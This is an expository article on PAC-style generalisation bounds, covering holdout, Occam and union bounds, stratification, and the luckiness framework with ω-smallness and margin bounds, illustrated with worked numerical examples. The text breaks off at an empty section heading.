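# Luckiness and PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds: how a hypothesis chosen by the data enters its own error bound

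## Testing a hypothesis on the data that chose it

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is an upper limit, computed from data already in hand, on how often a learned prediction rule will err on new data. It resembles the margin of error around an opinion poll. If the rule was chosen without using the data, the bound can be calculated as it would be for a series of coin flips. Usually, though, the learner has chosen the rule using the same data that tests it, and the bound then needs an extra part, called the complexity term, to account for that choice.

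In classical theory, that term depends on the richness of the whole collection of rules the learner might have returned, regardless of the sample. Other researchers let it depend on the sample and on the rule the learner did return. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth did so in 1986 for rules that can be rebuilt from a few of the training examples, an approach called sample compression. In 1998 John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues published the luckiness framework, which scores how favourable the observed sample is. David McAllester published his first PAC-Bayesian (PAC for "probably approximately correct") theorems the same year. In these, the term grows with how far the data moved the learner from a preference stated beforehand. All of this work builds on the simpler case of testing a rule on data that played no part in choosing it.

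### The setting

A learner receives examples, each an input with a label. In Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, for example, the input is a barometer reading and some observations of cloud, and the label is "rain" or "no rain". Each example is an independent draw from an unknown distribution D, so one draw does not affect the next. A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to predicted labels. A loss function assigns each prediction a number, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

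The true error R(h) is the probability that h errs on a new example from D. The empirical error R̂(h) is the fraction of a given sample on which h errs. If a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100, its empirical error is 0.38, but its true error is unknown and might be 0.5.

The set-up does not restrict D, so labels can be noisy, and the same input can have different labels on different days. It does require the examples to be independent, which Langford calls the only assumption in the model that nobody can verify. Independence holds approximately for days that are far apart. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, accept it for handwritten digits from many writers but reject it for drug discovery, where chemists pick by hand the few compounds they test. The new examples must also come from the same D as the old ones. Seldin (2025),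 in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. The bounds discussed here do not cover that case.

Even a properly drawn sample can be unrepresentative, just as a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row. Every bound therefore has a confidence parameter δ, which is the maximum probability that the bound fails. This probability is over draws of the sample, since the true error of a given hypothesis is fixed. With δ = 0.05, a person who repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples would state a false bound at most one time in twenty.

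### The holdout bound

Set n examples aside and choose h without looking at them. On each one h errs with probability p = R(h), independently of the others, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in n flips of a biased coin. The probability of k errors or fewer is the binomial tail

Bin(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j examples out of n. The tester knows k and wants p, so the next step is to run the formula backwards. The binomial tail inversion is the largest error rate under which a result this good would still have had probability at least δ:

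p̄(n, k, δ) = the largest p with Bin(n, k, p) ≥ δ.

Under the holdout bound, R(h) ≤ p̄(n, k, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, fix the true error p. The tail Bin(n, k, p) grows with k, so it is below δ only for counts from 0 up to some k*. The observed count falls in this range with probability Bin(n, k*, p), which is less than δ. If the count is higher, p satisfies the condition that defines p̄, and since p̄ is the largest value that does, it is at least p. Clopper and Pearson gave this confidence limit for the binomial distribution in 1934. Langford describes the bound as essentially perfectly tight because, for any sufficiently large true error, it fails with probability close to δ.

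With no errors the tail is just (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting that equal to δ gives

R(h) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled examples, trains on 800 and holds out 200. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so if the hypothesis makes no errors on the 200, its true error is at most 3.00/200, or 1.5%. With a holdout of 100, the limit is 3.0%. These are the lowest limits possible for holdouts of these sizes, because they assume no holdout errors.

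For other values of k a computer can invert the tail exactly, but a formula is useful in proofs, and the standard one is due to Chernoff. For any λ > 0, the number of errors K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity is large by its average, and here it gives at most e^(λk)(1 − p + pe^(−λ))ⁿ. The best choice of λ turns this into

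Bin(n, k, p) ≤ exp(−n · kl(k/n ‖ p)) for k/n < p,

where kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the binary relative entropy. It is zero when q = p and grows as the two rates move apart. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the empirical error is no lower than the true error or

kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Since kl(q ‖ p) is at least 2(p − q)², the bound also has a cruder form, R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which needs no numerical solving. Most textbooks print this version, but it is loose when errors are rare. The three calculations give the following results for a holdout of 200 and δ = 0.05.

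| Errors in 200 | Exact inversion | Relative entropy | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| 60 | 35.8% | 38.3% | 38.7% |

The gap in the top row arises because the variance of the binomial shrinks as the true error approaches zero, which the square-root form ignores. A common shortcut, the average error plus or minus two standard deviations, can instead give an interval that is too narrow. When Langford tried it on decision trees for a set of standard data sets, some intervals ran below 0 or above 1, and a tree with no test errors got an interval of width zero, although a finite test cannot prove that a tree is perfect.

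### What a fixed split costs

People want other bounds because this one, though simple and tight, requires setting aside 200 examples that the learner could have used for training. Langford points out that for some natural pairs of algorithm and problem, training on the extra examples reduces the true error from 0.5 to 0.

Holding out data for testing can ruin the hypothesis being tested, as the problem of learning parity shows. Suppose each input is a random string of 990 bits, and its label tells whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an even number of 1s. From 1,000 examples, linear algebra recovers the subset with probability above 99.9%. From 800 examples, a vast number of subsets fit equally well, and any wrong one mislabels exactly half of all strings. If 200 of the 1,000 examples are held out, the learner will almost certainly choose a wrong subset, and the test will correctly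 show an error rate near one half that the holdout itself caused. Parity is an extreme case, and most learning curves are far smoother, but training on fewer examples generally gives a worse hypothesis.

The size of the holdout is also a problem, because the experimenter has to choose it before knowing how hard the task is. Seldin considers two extremes. Testing on a single example gives an error estimate of either 0 or 1, while training on a single example and testing on the rest gives an excellent estimate of a worthless classifier's error. Seldin writes that there is no "gold answer" between them. If the task is easy and the true error is 0.1%, a holdout of 200 is too small to show it, since that would take about 3,000 examples without an error. If the task is hard, the learner may have needed all 200 for training.

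Cross-validation tries to avoid the choice by using each part of the data as the test set in turn. In its standard form it is a heuristic that is robust in practice but has no guarantee, and Seldin notes that one can construct cases where it fails.

A holdout can be used only once. Suppose a team tests a nearest-neighbour classifier on 200 held-out examples, dislikes the result, trains a neural network and adopts it because it does better on the same examples. Those examples have now helped to choose the hypothesis, so they no longer serve as a test set for it.

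### Many candidates and one sample

The derivation above does not justify training on all 1,000 examples and then putting the empirical error on those same examples into the holdout bound. It assumes n flips of the same coin, with a fixed p, and a hypothesis that depends on the flips has no such p. Seldin explains the failure by exchangeability. A tested example and a future one are interchangeable when the hypothesis is fixed in advance, but not when it is selected using the tested examples, because swapping one for the other might have led the learner to select a different hypothesis.

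von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the bluntest example. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. The learner memorises the label of every training input and predicts +1 everywhere else. Its empirical error is 0 and its true error is 1/2, at any sample size.

The same problem can arise without memorising if the learner has many candidates to choose from. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, each with a true error of 3%, whose mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that a particular one gets through 200 examples without an error is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.23%, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 90%. Since they all have the same true error, a flawless record is due to luck. A learner that picks a flawless candidate and quotes the 1.5% limit will therefore report half the true error in about nine samples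 out of ten.

In place of the holdout bound, we need the kind of bound that Herbrich and Williamson set as their goal in *Algorithmic Luckiness*. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the hypothesis the algorithm returns is at most its empirical error plus a complexity term that may depend on the algorithm and the sample.

The union bound supplies the simplest such term. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So with M hypotheses, run the holdout argument for each of them at confidence δ/M. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/M, and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ all M limits hold together, and therefore the limit for the selected hypothesis holds too, however the learner selected it. With no errors the limit becomes

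R(h) ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n.

For the thousand candidates and 200 examples this gives 5.0%, above the true 3%. The search enters the bound through the term ln M, which only doubles when the number of candidates grows from a thousand to a million. Statisticians use the same device, called Bonferroni's correction, when they test many null hypotheses at once, a parallel that also appears in the lecture slides *Occam's hammer*.

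Even the logarithm of the number of hypotheses can be large enough to make the union bound useless. Seldin imagines a learner that predicts from a student's number whether that student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, the sample contains n draws, and the learner may use any mapping, which makes 2²ⁿ hypotheses. One of them always fits the sample perfectly. At least half of the students are not in the sample, and the learner can only guess for those, so its expected true error is at least 1/4. The union bound in its square-root form gives a limit above 0.8 however large n is, which is true but useless because random guessing has an error of 1/2.

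### Unequal shares

Nothing in the argument requires equal shares. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" to spread over the hypotheses as one likes. Choose numbers P(h) ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1, and do it before seeing the examples. Run the holdout argument for each h at confidence δP(h). The failure probabilities again sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h with k errors satisfies

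R(h) ≤ p̄(n, k, δP(h)).

This is the Occam bound, which goes back to Blumer and colleagues in 1987. If h makes no errors on the sample, the bound is R(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. In the square-root form, ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). If all M hypotheses get equal shares, P(h) = 1/M, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln M again.

With equal shares, the complexity term was the same for every hypothesis. With unequal shares P(h), it is ln(1/P(h)), which depends on the hypothesis the data selected. Two hypotheses with the same empirical error can therefore have quite different error bounds if they were assigned different shares beforehand. Because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, a learner can also use it to choose the h with the best trade-off between empirical error and ln(1/P(h)).

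The name comes from one natural way of setting the shares. Write each hypothesis in some fixed binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let P(h) be 2 to the power of minus the length of the codeword. These shares sum to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is then the description length of h times ln 2. Short hypotheses get tight limits. (Whole neural networks can go through the same formula, once someone has compressed them.)

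For decision trees, Seldin counts 2^(2^d) binary trees of depth d, one for each way to label the 2^d leaves, and divides a total probability of 1/2^(d+1) equally among them. Then ln(1/P(h)) is (2^d + d + 1) ln 2. For a tree that makes no errors on the 1,000 examples of the running case, the limit on true error is 1.1% at depth 3, 2.9% at depth 5 and 19% at depth 8. The holdout of 200 gave a limit of 1.5%. A hypothesis with no errors on the full sample gets a limit at least as low if its P(h) was at least 1 in 160,000, about 17 bits of description. The learner can then train on all 1,000 examples instead of setting some aside. In Langford's measurements, a bound of this kind sometimes beat a holdout on small data sets.

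The shares must not depend on the examples. If they could, the learner would give the winning hypothesis the whole budget, the complexity term would vanish, and we would again get the false 1.5% from the thousand candidates. P can otherwise be anything. It need not express a belief, and a bad choice of P makes the bound loose but not false. Langford presents both bounds as a game in which a learner tries to convince a sceptical verifier. For the holdout bound, the learner must commit to a hypothesis before seeing the test examples. For the Occam bound, it must commit only to P before seeing the training examples, and can choose the hypothesis afterwards.

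In the weather example, choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data widens the interval only a little. In Langford's calculation, with 38 errors in 100 days and δ = 0.1, a two-sided exact interval for the error rate of "never rain", fixed in advance, runs from 0.30 to 0.47. If the same 100 days were also used to select "never rain", and its share of δ was one tenth, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.51.

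Langford shows that no proof can tighten the Occam bound in general. For any P, n, k and δ there is a learning problem on which, with probability at least δ − δ², some hypothesis has k errors or fewer and a true error no smaller than its Occam limit. At δ = 0.05 that probability is 4.75%, close to the 5% the bound allows. In the construction, each hypothesis uses its own feature of the input and the features err independently, so the bad events rarely coincide and the sum of their probabilities only slightly overestimates the chance that at least one occurs.

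Real hypotheses usually overlap in their errors. Neighbouring settings of a classifier make nearly the same mistakes, but the union bound ignores this overlap and counts each setting separately. If all the hypotheses were the same function, the plain holdout bound would be correct and the whole complexity term unnecessary. The union bound can therefore be improved, but only with further information about the problem. A more basic limitation is that it covers only countably many hypotheses. With real-valued parameters there are too many for each to have positive probability, and the bound on the error is 1 for any hypothesis with P(h) = 0.

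### Inserting a quantity observed afterwards

A researcher can also allocate the budget to things other than hypotheses. Suppose the researcher can prove, for each fixed value of some quantity, that hypotheses with that value have a small true error. The quantity might be the number of training examples that the learned classifier uses. Its value is unknown until the learner has run, so the researcher cannot know in advance which statement will be needed.

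Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, handle this with the stratification lemma. Let Φ₁, …, Φₛ be statements about the sample and a confidence level, and suppose that for every i and every δ, Φᵢ(sample, δ) holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for any positive numbers p₁, …, pₛ with sum at most 1, all the statements Φᵢ(sample, δpᵢ) hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is again the union bound. Since all the statements hold at once, the researcher may use the one that matches the observed value, and the only change is an extra ln(1/pᵢ) wherever the original statement had ln(1/δ).

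Herbrich and colleagues apply it twice, to the number of examples a linear classifier uses and to a whole number computed from its margin, the distance it keeps between the training examples and its decision boundary. Each can take at most m values, where m is the number of examples, so equal shares of 1/m add 2 ln m in total to the numerator of their bound. For 1,000 examples that is 13.8, or about 1.4 percentage points when the denominator is 1,000. Unequal shares can give a tighter bound when small values are expected. With pᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)), an observed value of 10 adds 4.7 to the numerator, whereas equal shares over a thousand values would add 6.9.

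The lemma also reduces the problem of the fixed split. An experimenter can choose ten holdout sizes in advance, train a separate hypothesis for each, give each test a tenth of the budget, and then report the lowest of the ten limits. If the lowest comes from the holdout of 200, again with no errors, the limit rises from 1.5% to 2.6%.

In every such use, the list of values and their shares must be fixed before the sample is drawn. A continuous quantity such as the margin must first be rounded so that the list is countable. The lemma also does not prove the individual statements Φᵢ. These are easy to prove for a holdout of fixed size, because the test examples played no role in training. A quantity like the margin needs a different kind of argument, because the learner has usually tried to make it large on the same examples used to measure it.

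## The luckiness framework: complexity measured on the observed sample

Structural risk minimisation (SRM), published by Vladimir Vapnik in 1982, divides the confidence budget δ among classes of hypotheses instead of single hypotheses. Before seeing the examples, the researcher arranges the hypotheses in nested classes, from simple to rich, and gives each class a share of δ. For linear classifiers, class i might contain those that use only the first i features. The learner finds the best hypothesis in each class, adds a penalty for the richness of the class to the empirical error, and returns the hypothesis with the lowest total. According to *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, the penalty is usually close to an upper limit on the gap between empirical and true error that holds for every distribution, and such a limit may be too large for the distribution at hand.

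Some natural hierarchies depend on the sample. For example, "all linear classifiers with a margin of at least 0.2" is a different class for each sample, because the margin depends on where the training examples lie. The original form of SRM does not cover such hierarchies. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues extended SRM to cover them in *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation* (1996), followed by the journal version, *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998). In their extension, the researcher fixes only a rule for ordering the hypotheses, and the sample determines the order. The researcher must also prove that the rule has a certain property, and we need to go through the classical proof to see why.

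### The double-sample argument

There are too many linear classifiers for the union bound, but they can label a finite set of points in only finitely many ways. Rules of the form "+1 from t upwards", for example, can label n points on a line in only n + 1 ways, although t can take infinitely many values. Each pattern of labels is called a behaviour of the class on those points, and the growth function gives the largest number of behaviours on any set of n points.

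Counting behaviours on the training sample is not enough, because two hypotheses can agree on every training example and still have very different true errors. In 1971 Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis addressed this problem by comparing the training sample with an imagined second sample of the same size, called the ghost sample, which appears only in the proof. Together the two samples form the double sample.

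A hypothesis h may make no errors on m training examples even though its true error exceeds ε. Because the ghost sample played no part in choosing h, h makes more than εm errors on it on average, and at least εm/2 with probability at least one half (provided that εm is at least 2). So the probability that such an h exists is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes no errors on the training half and at least εm/2 on the ghost half. This second event depends only on the errors that hypotheses make on the 2m points, not on their true error. Philips (2005), in *Data-Dependent Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, proves that a step of this kind remains valid even if the class of hypotheses depends on the training half.

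We hold the 2m examples fixed, pair each training example with a ghost example, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. All the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so the swaps do not change any probability. If a single behaviour makes k errors on the 2m examples, where k is at least εm/2, the training half is free of errors only if all k land in the ghost half. The coin tosses produce this outcome with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

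If the class has N behaviours on the double sample, the union bound multiplies that probability by N. With the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, the total is at most 2N · 2^(−εm/2). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class with no training errors satisfies

R(h) ≤ (2/m)(log₂ N + log₂(2/δ)).

The usual way to limit N is through the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways, or "shatter". By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v has at most (2em/v)ᵛ behaviours on 2m points, as long as v is no larger than 2m. This grows only as a power of m, whereas the number of possible patterns, 2²ᵐ, grows exponentially. Linear classifiers with n features and a boundary through the origin have VC dimension n. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the true error is 7.6% when v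 is 3, 19% when v is 10 and 69% when v is 50, and the bound is vacuous when v is 100.

These figures show why a hierarchy is attractive. Suppose a researcher uses ten nested classes with VC dimensions from 3 to 50 and gives each a tenth of the budget, which adds 0.7 percentage points to every limit. If a hypothesis in the smallest class fits the sample, the limit is 8.2%. If only the largest class contains a hypothesis that fits, the limit is 69.4%, compared with 68.7% if the researcher had used that class from the start. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly describes SRM as giving the lucky a significant gain and the unlucky only a small loss.

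The penalty is small here because the ten shares are equal, and the 2026 paper also assumes equal weights. With an infinite hierarchy the shares have to shrink, and a learner can do badly if the good hypothesis is far down the list. In *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, Pour and Ben-David (2025) construct a hierarchy in which the n-th class has VC dimension n. For any standard SRM learner and any sample size, they find a distribution on which the learner's true error is exactly 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. On the same distribution, their own learner, which does not use fixed weights, has an error bound that falls towards zero as the sample grows.

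### Letting the sample order the hypotheses

A luckiness function L(h, z) assigns a number to a hypothesis h and a sample z, and a higher number means a more favourable combination. The researcher chooses the function in advance, but its values depend on the data. The order of the examples in z must not affect it. (Description-length theory also has luckiness functions, which weight whole samples, as in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017).)

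The lucky set H(h, z) contains every hypothesis g that is at least as lucky as h on the sample z, meaning L(g, z) ≥ L(h, z). If g is luckier than h, the lucky set of g lies inside the lucky set of h. The lucky sets are therefore nested, like the classes in SRM, but the nesting can change with the sample.

We cannot replace N in the classical bound by the number of behaviours of H(h, z) on the training sample, because the coin tosses swap examples between the two halves and the union bound needs a list of behaviours that stays the same however the coins fall. A lucky set computed from the training half changes with every swap. Computing the set from all 2m examples would keep it fixed, since L ignores their order, but the learner has only the training half and so cannot compute it.

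The missing link is a condition called ω-smallness. Let ω(L, m, δ) be a function that the researcher also fixes in advance. The luckiness function is ω-small if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the double sample (z, z′), every hypothesis h satisfies

number of behaviours of H(h, zz′) on zz′ ≤ ω(L(h, z), m, δ).

The left side depends on both halves, while the right side depends only on the luckiness of h on the training half. So a hypothesis that is lucky on the training half must, with high probability, belong to a small set when the ghost examples are added. The condition must hold for every distribution, because the researcher does not know which one produced the data.

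The original version, called "probable smoothness", also allows the researcher to delete a small fraction of the double sample before counting, which adds a term to the bound. Philips follows a later presentation by Herbrich and Williamson, which has no deletions. Herbrich and Williamson measure the size of a lucky set by counting the members that differ noticeably from one another on the double sample, so their version also applies to losses other than 0 and 1.

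### The bound for hypotheses with no errors

The classical proof needs only a small change. Fix a whole number d and collect all hypotheses whose lucky sets have at most 2ᵈ behaviours on the double sample. Swapping examples does not change this collection. The collection as a whole also has at most 2ᵈ behaviours. If it had more, we could pick one hypothesis for each of 2ᵈ + 1 different behaviours. The least lucky of these would have all the others in its lucky set, so that set would have more than 2ᵈ behaviours, and the hypothesis would not belong to the collection. The union bound therefore has only 2ᵈ terms, although nobody could have listed these hypotheses before seeing the data.

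On the double sample, two things can go wrong. ω-smallness can fail, which has probability at most δ/4 if the researcher evaluates ω at confidence δ/4. Or some hypothesis in the collection makes no errors on the training half and at least εm/2 on the ghost half, which has probability at most 2ᵈ · 2^(−εm/2). Choose ε so that this is δ/4 as well. The sum is δ/2, and the ghost-sample factor of 2 makes it δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h that makes no training errors and has ω(L(h, z), m, δ/4) ≤ 2ᵈ satisfies

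R(h) ≤ (2/m)(d + log₂(4/δ)).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 5.3% for d = 20 and 11.3% for d = 50. The limit depends on the VC dimension, or any other property of the full class, only if that property enters ω.

The researcher still has to name d before seeing the sample, so the stratification lemma applies here too. If each d has a share pᵈ of the budget, the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ (2/m)(d + log₂(4/(δpᵈ))), if ω(L(h, z), m, δpᵈ/4) ≤ 2ᵈ.

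With 1,000 examples, the limit can be under 1 only if d is below 500, so 500 equal shares are enough. Dividing into 500 shares adds 1.8 percentage points to the limit, which becomes 7.1% for d = 20.

### Why a large margin can replace a small number of features

The margin was the main reason for developing the framework. Support vector machines, which Vapnik and co-workers had introduced, choose the linear classifier with the largest margin. They often predicted well when there were far more features than examples, a case in which the classical bound is vacuous.

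A linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1 predicts the sign of w · x, where every input x has length at most R. If it labels all training examples correctly, its margin γ is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. If the margin is wide, the boundary can tilt slightly without changing how any training example is classified, so in a proof we don't need to distinguish the classifier from others with similar weight vectors.

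The covering number at scale γ/2 makes this precise. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that, for every classifier, at least one of them differs from the classifier's output w · x by less than γ/2 at all 2m points of the double sample. Suppose h has a margin of at least γ on the training half, and let g be a function in the cover that is this close to h. Then g is on the correct side by more than γ/2 at every training point. Wherever h errs in the ghost half, g is either on the wrong side or on the correct side by less than γ/2. We can therefore apply the coin-toss argument to each function in the cover, counting the points where its margin is less than γ/2, and the covering number replaces N in the classical formula.

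To bound the covering number, we need a version of the VC dimension that accounts for distance, called the fat-shattering dimension. At scale γ, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in all possible ways while keeping its output at least γ above or below a reference level at each point. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound with the fat-shattering dimension* explains that a generalised version of Sauer's lemma bounds the covering number using the fat-shattering dimension, just as the original lemma bounds the growth function using the VC dimension.

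For linear classifiers this dimension is at most (R/γ)². Suppose the classifiers can shatter k points x₁, …, xₖ at scale γ, and take all reference levels to be zero. Then for any choice of signs bᵢ = ±1, some w of length 1 satisfies bᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these k inequalities gives w · (Σ bᵢxᵢ) ≥ kγ, so the vector Σ bᵢxᵢ has length at least kγ. If the signs are chosen by fair coin tosses, the average squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ, because the cross terms average to zero. This sum is at most kR², so for some choice of signs the length is at most R√k. Hence kγ ≤ R√k, and k ≤ (R/γ)². Other reference levels rᵢ add Σ bᵢrᵢ to the right side of the summed inequality. The bound still holds because this term is non-negative for either the chosen signs or their opposites, and both give a vector of the same length.

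This argument does not depend on the number of features. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 features and length at most 1, and the learner finds a classifier with a margin of 0.2. The VC dimension is 10,000, ten times the number of examples in the running case, but the fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.2 is at most 25. It would still be at most 25 with a million features. With 10,000 features and a margin of 0.01, the same formula would give 10,000, which is no better than the VC dimension.

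The covering argument assumes a fixed margin γ. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* notes that most margin-based classifiers instead maximise the margin during training. The remedy is again to stratify, for instance over the margins R, R/2, R/4 and so on.

When the margin is the luckiness function, a classifier with a wide margin on the training half may still pass very close to a few ghost examples or misclassify them. Its margin on the double sample is then tiny or negative, and its lucky set contains almost every classifier. Probable smoothness helps because it allows some examples to be deleted. With high probability, only a small fraction of the ghost examples cause this problem, and once they are deleted, the classifier keeps a good part of its margin and belongs to a small lucky set.

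### The VC dimension of the observed inputs

The luckiness function can also depend only on the sample. Let u be the empirical VC dimension, which is the size of the largest subset of the observed inputs that the class shatters, and define the luckiness as −u. All hypotheses are then equally lucky on a given sample, so every lucky set is the whole class. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 features but all lie in a three-dimensional subspace, unknown to the researcher. Linear classifiers through the origin can shatter at most three such points, so u is at most 3. Pour and Ben-David point out that a class with infinite VC dimension can have a finite one on the samples that a particular distribution produces.

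Here ω-smallness is fairly easy to prove. Suppose the largest shattered subset of the double sample has v points. A random split puts about half of them in the training half, and the class shatters every subset of a set it shatters, so u is unlikely to be far below v/2. A Chernoff bound for random splits gives v ≤ 4(u + ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Sauer's lemma then bounds the number of behaviours on the double sample.

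For the three-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the smallness condition at confidence δ/4 guarantees that v is at most 29. This limits the true error to 45%, before any increase from stratification. A researcher who had known about the subspace beforehand would have got a limit of 7.6%. With 100,000 examples, the two limits are 0.8% and 0.1%. The empirical VC dimension therefore gives a useful bound where the classical one gives none, but the researcher needs many more examples than someone who knew the structure in advance.

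Later work measured the richness of a class on the sample more finely. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved error bounds from estimates of how closely a class can match random noise at the observed inputs. If a class can match random plus and minus signs well, a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence of low error on new data. Philips shows that such a measure can also replace the count of behaviours in ω-smallness, which avoids some of the looseness of the union bound.

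### Finding other luckiness functions

A researcher with a new idea of what makes a sample favourable must find a matching ω and prove smallness for all distributions. Philips calls this difficult in general because the condition is so technical, and adds that "there is no general recipe" for new pairs of functions. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) also write, in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, that pairs other than those for the margin and the empirical VC dimension are "quite difficult" to find, but they cite Philips for this, so it is not independent evidence. The 1998 paper gave four examples of luckiness functions, but the list of well-known ones has remained short.

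Philips also placed luckiness in a wider theory of hypothesis classes that depend on the sample. One replaces the class computed from the training half with one computed symmetrically from the double sample, and shows that this raises the probability of a large gap between the halves by at most δ. ω-smallness is one way to show this. The theory explains why luckiness works, but Philips concedes that it has not led to "structurally new learning results", and choosing a good symmetric class takes ingenuity, as choosing a luckiness function does.

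Foster and colleagues propose a different condition, hypothesis set stability. The learner uses the sample to select a set of hypotheses and then picks one from that set. The procedure is β-stable if, whenever one training example changes, every hypothesis in the old set has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most β on every possible example. One of their bounds adds two terms to the empirical error, a measure of how well the selected sets fit random signs and

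(1 + 2βm) √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

If β is 1/m, this second term is 11.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Foster and colleagues describe stability as simpler than ω-smallness and often easier to bound. But β must hold for every pair of neighbouring samples, however unfavourable, so a lucky sample does not lower it.

### The size of the constants

The double sample loosens the bound (2/m)(d + log₂(4/δ)). With N hypotheses fixed in advance, the union bound has a term ln N/m where the double-sample bound has 2 log₂ N/m, which is 2.9 times as large. A factor of 2 arises because the proof requires only half of the expected errors to appear in the ghost sample. The rest arises because a coin toss hides each error with probability 1/2. In the running case, a holdout of 200 with no errors gave a limit of 1.5%. The luckiness bound on all 1,000 examples matches that only if d is at most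 1, which means the lucky hypotheses have at most two behaviours in total.

The margin bound is much looser still, because the generalised form of Sauer's lemma is weaker than the original. With explicit constants and one division of the budget among margins, the covering argument leads to a bound of

R(h) ≤ (2/m)(k log₂(8em/k) log₂(32m) + log₂(8m/δ)), with k = 64R²/γ².

The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/8, which multiplies (R/γ)² by 64. For a margin of 0.2 and R = 1, k is therefore 1,600 instead of 25, and the bound falls below 1 only at about 1.1 million examples. Even when γ equals R, the largest possible margin, this takes about 35,000 examples. The theorem shows how the error depends on the margin and that the number of features can drop out, but it gives no useful bound for samples of ordinary size.

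*PAC-Bayes & Margins* later obtained a margin bound with a different proof. Its constants are 9 or 18, whereas it lists those in earlier bounds as "1000 or unstated", and it removes a factor of (log m)² from the number of examples required. Much of the looseness in the earlier bounds therefore came from the covering proof, not from using the margin to measure luck. Philips's general luckiness theorem holds with probability 1 − 12δ and contains an unspecified constant C, so it shows how the error bound shrinks but does not give its numerical value.

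### Samples that no hypothesis fits perfectly

Pour and Ben-David write that the luckiness framework "applies only to the realizable setting", in which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, and they attribute this restriction to probable smoothness. This is correct for the 1998 luckiness theorem, which requires a hypothesis with no training errors. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues also proved a result in the 1998 paper that trades training errors against better generalisation, but it concerns hierarchies fixed in advance.

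The restriction is not essential to the idea, however. ω-smallness in the form given above limits the number of behaviours in a lucky set and makes no reference to errors. Only the coin-toss step used the absence of training errors, and it has a substitute. For a single behaviour, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the random swaps make the two halves differ in error rate by ε/2 or more in a given direction with probability at most e^(−mε²/8). The rest of the proof goes through as before, and every h with ω(L(h, z), m, δ/4) ≤ 2ᵈ then satisfies

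R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(8(d ln 2 + ln(4/δ))/m).

Philips proves a theorem of this type for any loss between 0 and 1, which contradicts the claim that the framework as a whole cannot handle training errors. Philips credits the original proof to the 1998 paper. That credit is generous, because the 1998 theorem covered only the case of zero training errors.

Allowing errors loosens the bound because the complexity term is now a square root. For 1,000 examples and d = 20, the term rises from 5.3 to 38 percentage points. The researcher also needs a luckiness function that is still meaningful when the hypothesis errs. The empirical VC dimension qualifies because it does not involve the labels, but a single misclassified example makes the plain margin negative, however well the classifier separates the rest. Later margin bounds therefore measure how far each example falls short of a chosen margin, so that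 a few bad examples do not make the measure useless.

### Hypotheses that the learner would never choose

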